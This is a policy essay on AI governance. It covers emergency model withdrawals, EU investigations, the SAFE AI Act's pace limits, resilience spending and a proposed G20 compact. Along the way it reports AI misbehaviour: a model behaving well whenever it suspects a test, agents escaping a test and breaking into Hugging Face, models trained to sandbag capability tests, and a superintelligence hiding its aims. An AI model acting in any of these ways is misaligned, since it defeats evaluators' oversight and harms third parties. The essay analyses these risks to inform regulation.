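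Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 100 test scenarios would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it suspects a test in 96 scenarios, only four are informative, and it has a 66% chance of passing them all. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise, so we can't conclude from the 96% figure that Mythos 5.2 misled anyone. But such frequent suspicion makes a good result much harder to interpret, and an if-then commitment has no effect if its condition never appears to be met.

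### Emergency action

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly said that companies did not need a licence. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that they now need one in practice.

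The withdrawal shows how fast a government can act on a particular model, but the grounds for the action are much less clear. By early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing system, The Information reported. The federal government stopped two models without a published definition. California has published one but cannot use it to stop a release. A company trying to avoid another withdrawal would not know which test result to worry about, and outsiders could not judge whether the action had prevented anything.

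The European Commission has moved more slowly. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report. That would be about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission gained the power to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer only on 2 August, after that incident. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which makes them a much greater threat than California's.

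The investigations may fail however dangerous the agents were, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before putting them on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't cover the tests. If they are right, the Act applies only once a company puts a model on the market, even though its agents might break into someone else's computers months earlier.

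U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared it with two other major proposals in early December, when none of the three had become law. One of the others, the SAFE AI Act, would apply earlier, to the conditions under which companies develop AI.

Approval before release is better than reporting afterwards because officials can act before anyone is hurt. But it still depends on choosing the right event. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a check at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face unless it also covered internal use. Approval would also do nothing about hospitals and ministries later coming to depend on a model that was safe when officials approved it.

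### Should governments wait for a crisis?

Some people think strong rules will come only after a disaster, whatever their merits. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that international cooperation is nearly impossible at present. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights. In a crisis, governments would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and governments would lose more by doing nothing than by cooperating.

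Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to be ready for a crisis, and they study three past ones. After the financial crisis of 2007-08, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. After the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which hackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment, several countries strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat it mainly as a warning. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use institutions, experts and monitoring systems that already exist.

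The paper therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance, giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and building the technical means to shut a model down. It also recommends that governments set "pre-defined trigger conditions" for using emergency powers and answer to voters for how they use those powers. Such conditions would have made the June withdrawal easier to judge. They would also raise the same problems of definition that companies and regulators already have, but people would have time to argue about them before an emergency.

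Nuclear accidents support the emphasis on preparation. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties within five months, one on warning other countries about an accident and one on providing help after it. Radioactive fallout had crossed many borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already included both the Soviet Union and its Western rivals and had staff who could draft a treaty. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to major reforms in the United States but no treaty, since it harmed nobody abroad. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding international plan.

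These cases are less conclusive than they look. Fukushima may have led to so little new law partly because the treaties from 1986 were already in force. COVID-19 also shows that preparation isn't enough, because the World Health Organization had existed for over seventy years and binding rules required its members to report outbreaks. At most, the cases suggest that a good response usually requires groundwork, and there are too few of them to be sure of that.

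A plan that relies on a crisis also needs the right kind of crisis to come first. The July incident that OpenAI called a warning shot helped bring about the European investigations, but it did not produce a treaty. A larger incident might, if it came in time. A superintelligence that hid its aims until it could win would provide no such incident, because its first open attack would leave no chance to respond. Accumulative risks might provide one too late, as Vredenburgh argues, and gradual disempowerment might provide none.

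An example with invented numbers shows how these two problems combine. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a clear warning shot comes before a catastrophe, and that the warning leads to adequate action 50% of the time if governments have prepared and 10% of the time if they haven't. Waiting for the warning succeeds 30% of the time with preparation and 6% without it. Preparation makes success five times as likely, so Wilkinson and colleagues are right to press for it. But prepared governments still fail 70% of the time, and in more than half of those failures there was no warning.

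A warning can also be a measurement of slow change rather than a disaster. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which they could recognise because their station had been recording ozone levels since 1957. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since eliminated nearly all production of those gases. By then governments had been negotiating for years and substitutes were in development, so the groundwork existed in this case too.

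## What would policy aimed at preconditions do, and what would it cost?

The Montreal Protocol acted directly on a precondition. It listed the gases destroying the ozone layer and required rich countries to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the 1990s, and anyone could check the result in tonnes. A similar policy for AI would need a condition to change, a measure to change it, an indicator of whether the measure is working, and a body with the power to act. The table gives possible examples for the conditions people blame most often.

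| Condition | Possible measure | Possible indicator | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing between companies and states | Limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow | Length of the tasks AI can finish alone | The US Commerce Department; governments together through the G20 |
| Reliance on a few models | A second supplier, or a tested way to work without AI | Share of hospitals or banks that would stop if one model failed | Financial regulators, but almost nobody in other industries |
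| Weak infrastructure | Security rules and deadlines for urgent fixes | Days needed to restore a service after an attack | Cybersecurity agencies and each industry's regulator |
| Loss of human skill and oversight | Regular practice without AI; a minimum of human review | How well staff work when the AI is off | Employers, professional bodies and ministries |
| Concentration of power | Competition law, taxes, limits on automated police and soldiers | Shares of wealth and computing power | Competition authorities, parliaments and courts |

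Some of these indicators would be cheap to collect. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using AI to spot growths in other examinations. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% to 22%. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors had lost skill, but a health ministry could ask every clinic for this detection rate each year.

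Concentration of power is harder to assign to anyone. A competition authority can block a merger between two AI companies, but no authority is responsible for checking whether AI would let a government manage without most of its soldiers.

### Limiting the pace

The most direct attempt to slow a race is a draft bill in the US Congress, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline in November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

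The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would also work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it, even internally. These tests would happen much earlier than a check at release, but agents could still escape during them.

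Limits on capabilities and limits on inputs have different weaknesses. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. That is an eightfold increase in a year. If CAISI allowed only one doubling every eight months, the yearly increase would be about 2.8-fold. But a company can't measure a model's capabilities until it has at least partly trained the model, so the model might pass the limit before anybody knew.

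Officials can check inputs such as computing power in advance, but limiting them does not limit other sources of progress. Suppose that each year companies use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently. Freezing computing power would cut the combined annual growth from ninefold to threefold. If AI systems were doing the research, efficiency might improve faster than before.

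To measure human oversight, CAISI would also learn more by asking how much AI-written code each engineer has to check than by asking what share of the code AI writes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The 80% is a poor guide to oversight because people might still read every line. But if they spend the same number of hours reading as before, each line gets about an eighth of the attention.

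Companies could also agree to slow down without a law. Three state lawmakers called for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* quotes Anthropic as writing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that the company wants people to talk about an option it doesn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of warning about disaster and then racing ahead anyway.

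Marcus and Sacks may be right about Anthropic's motives, but a sincere company would have the same difficulty, because its rivals would carry on if it stopped. This is a good argument for a law that applies to every company in a country. It is also an argument for an international agreement, since the SAFE AI Act could not slow down a developer in China.

### Preparing society to absorb shocks

Resilience measures prepare society for AI's effects without restricting its progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for them in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to rearrange their work around a new technology. They mostly recommend policies that would be useful even if this forecast were wrong, such as early warning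 systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords, illustrates the case for putting defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to catch the fraud, and they can do so whichever model the criminal used.

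Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that it would make everyone depend on the same few models, and that the protection would fail once one capable model leaked. They prefer more competition and more openly available models, but they concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

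That concession means that improving one precondition can make another worse. For example, publishing a model's weights reduces reliance on a few suppliers, but it also brings more competitors into the race, and in the earlier virus example it gave the terrorists a second source of help. Someone has to decide which of these effects is larger, and the answer depends partly on how soon a superintelligence is likely.

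Fast progress in AI models does not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which is mainly about how quickly organisations adopt them. A bigger difficulty for the forecast is that attackers may adopt AI much faster than their victims do, and if only the defenders are slow, slow adoption gives them no extra time. A criminal group can start using a new model the same afternoon, whereas a hospital first needs a budget, a contract and some training. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that November 2026 had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined.

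Some governments already pay for defences. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that searched widely used software for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the three winning teams shared $8.5 million in prizes. This was good value, but repairs also have to be installed, and a year later many PHP servers were running outdated versions.

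Britain's programme is larger. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest budget provides £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. An earlier spending review had provided £200 million. It is too soon to judge the new money by its results, but it has to cover many institutions. Divided among England's roughly 24,000 schools alone, the £500 million would come to about £21,000 per school.

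The government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In late November, an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham believes AI tools made it possible. The bill might not cover that department, because the government has so far promised only to review whether its own services should follow the new rules.

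### An agreement between governments

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. He has presented Britain as an honest broker since September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

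None of the four guardrails limits how fast companies may develop AI, so the Compact would affect the race only indirectly. It could still help, because governments often race when they don't know how far ahead their rivals are. If American and Chinese officials could check what developers in the other country were doing, they would have less reason to assume the worst.

Checking compliance is the difficult part, especially if China keeps inspectors away from its models' weights, as Wilkinson and colleagues expect. Inspectors could monitor computing power instead, though Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the huge scale of AI infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. A large data centre is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a city, but an inspector outside can't tell whether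 its chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would require.

Kasirzadeh's proposal is broader than the Compact or the SAFE AI Act. She would combine distributed monitoring of AI's effects across society with central oversight of advanced AI development. In practice, a bank regulator might track how many banks depend on one supplier, a health ministry might track its doctors' skills, and an electoral commission might track fabricated news. One office would receive their reports and supervise the companies that build the most capable models.

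Bringing the reports together is useful if the effects multiply, because each regulator might see only a small rise in risk even when the combined rise is large. The central office would also need the authority to act on what it read, or its warnings could go unheeded, as the early warning about OpenAI's agents did.

### Conditions that belong to nobody

All these plans depend on metrics that may not exist yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of federal plans from earlier that year, the Institute for Security and Technology found that nobody had developed the necessary metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control. It expected developing them to take several years. Even if Congress ordered CAISI to limit the growth of capabilities now, CAISI would first have to decide what to measure.

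Once a regulator had chosen a test to measure the length of tasks that models can complete, companies would have a reason to manipulate the results. A company that had to keep its models below a limit could train them to do badly on the kinds of task in the test. Using several tests, and keeping some of them secret, would make this harder.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST, the US standards agency, track the capabilities involved. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, its sponsors call it a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The plan is modest, but a limit on the pace of research would be hard to enforce without this tracking.

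Even when a precondition is measurable, no one may be responsible for it. An AI company has to explain itself if a terrorist gets past its safeguards, but if half the country's radiographers can no longer read a scan without AI, the hospitals can blame the universities, which can blame the health ministry. A government can fix part of this quite cheaply by making one body responsible for each precondition and requiring it to publish the indicator every year.

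A vague aim can also be an excuse for delay. Lawrence and Homer-Dixon complained that politicians talk about campfires to avoid cutting emissions, but they could just as easily talk about global competition to avoid inspecting a single company. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. That may be sensible if rules in one country would only drive developers elsewhere, but it also postpones work that Britain could do alone.

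Almost everything affects some precondition, so a government could use preconditions to justify almost any power. It might claim the right to supervise newspapers in order to protect public debate, or to read everyone's messages in order to prevent cyberattacks. Surveillance of this sort is one of the conditions that weaken society in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario.

The SAFE AI Act is narrower than that. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. The power to limit growth in capabilities is much more open-ended, since it would let officials decide how fast a whole industry may advance. It would be safer if CAISI had to publish its reasons for each limit and each limit expired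 unless renewed.

### Will it come too late?

The most serious objection is that these measures could come too late. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, which would be fast for a bill that is still a discussion draft, they would take effect in December 2028, the last month of the period in Clark's forecast.

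AI models would also change a great deal during the wait. If the length of the tasks they can finish kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. Eight-hour tasks would become tasks of about 180 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares this worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He and Clark both work for a company that profits when people believe AI is becoming very powerful, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion.

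The UK AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, is also worried. It told Burnham that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". It also described how far companies already rely on AI to do research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.

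The objection is stronger for some conditions than for others. Training a generation of doctors to work without AI takes many years, but the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is a drafting choice that could be shortened. The same draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders halting a model almost at once. In early December, the White House's AI task force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The Bank of England also changed a condition immediately in March 2020, when it cut banks' capital buffers.

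A hospital can also become more resilient in a few months. The hospital in the earlier example, with eighty attempted break-ins a year and a 1% success rate, would suffer 0.8 breaches a year on average. If each breach shut down its systems for three weeks, it would lose about 17 days a year, compared with about two when there were ten attempts. Better backups and regular practice with paper records might cut each shutdown to two days. The hospital would then lose 1.6 days a year, less than before the attacks increased, even though these measures would not prevent any breaches.

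This can work without anyone guessing the trigger. The same backups and paper records would help if the hospital's AI supplier went bankrupt, or if an ordinary software company made a mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Because one precaution covers so many events, it can be worth paying for even if each event is unlikely. Backups would help little against a superintelligence that already had the means to attack, so the timing objection still mostly holds for that danger.

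### Who pays?

The known public costs are small. An earlier bill, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Britain's £700 million is about £10 per person. That spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a £300 billion disaster, which is less than the pandemic cost the British government, by only about a quarter of a percentage point. No one has shown that it would.

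| Measure | Who pays most | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on pace | AI companies and their investors | People who would have benefited sooner from better AI |
| Resilience | Taxpayers, and the services that must meet new rules | Customers of those services |
| The Manchester Compact | Developers that must disclose risks and admit inspectors | Governments that give up some secrecy |

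Limits on the pace of AI development would probably cause much greater losses, most of which would never appear in a budget. If better AI would have led to a treatment that saves 50,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would result in 50,000 more deaths, and the patients' families would never know that the delay was responsible.

Investors would also lose money, and others might too. AI companies have borrowed so heavily that a sudden limit on growth could set off the fall in their value that already worries people in financial markets. A policy meant to improve one precondition would then have triggered a financial crisis. This risk is the best argument for giving companies some notice, but it isn't an argument for 18 months in particular.

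Companies that operate across the United States also face a different law in each state that passes one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that this patchwork is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace it. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum and let states go further. Large developers can afford lawyers for every state more easily than small ones can, so differing state laws might increase the industry's reliance on a few companies unless the rules exempt small developers.

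The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, who now bear much of the cost. A hospital pays for its own defences against attacks made with other companies' AI models, and a company whose systems are damaged by an escaped agent may have to sue without a clear rule in its favour. Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent such accidents. It would not help with a slow loss of skill or influence, because nobody could tell which developer had caused it.

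An international agreement also has to divide its costs between countries. In 1991, rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay to give up gases restricted by the Montreal Protocol, which gave them a reason to join. Burnham has so far offered other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.
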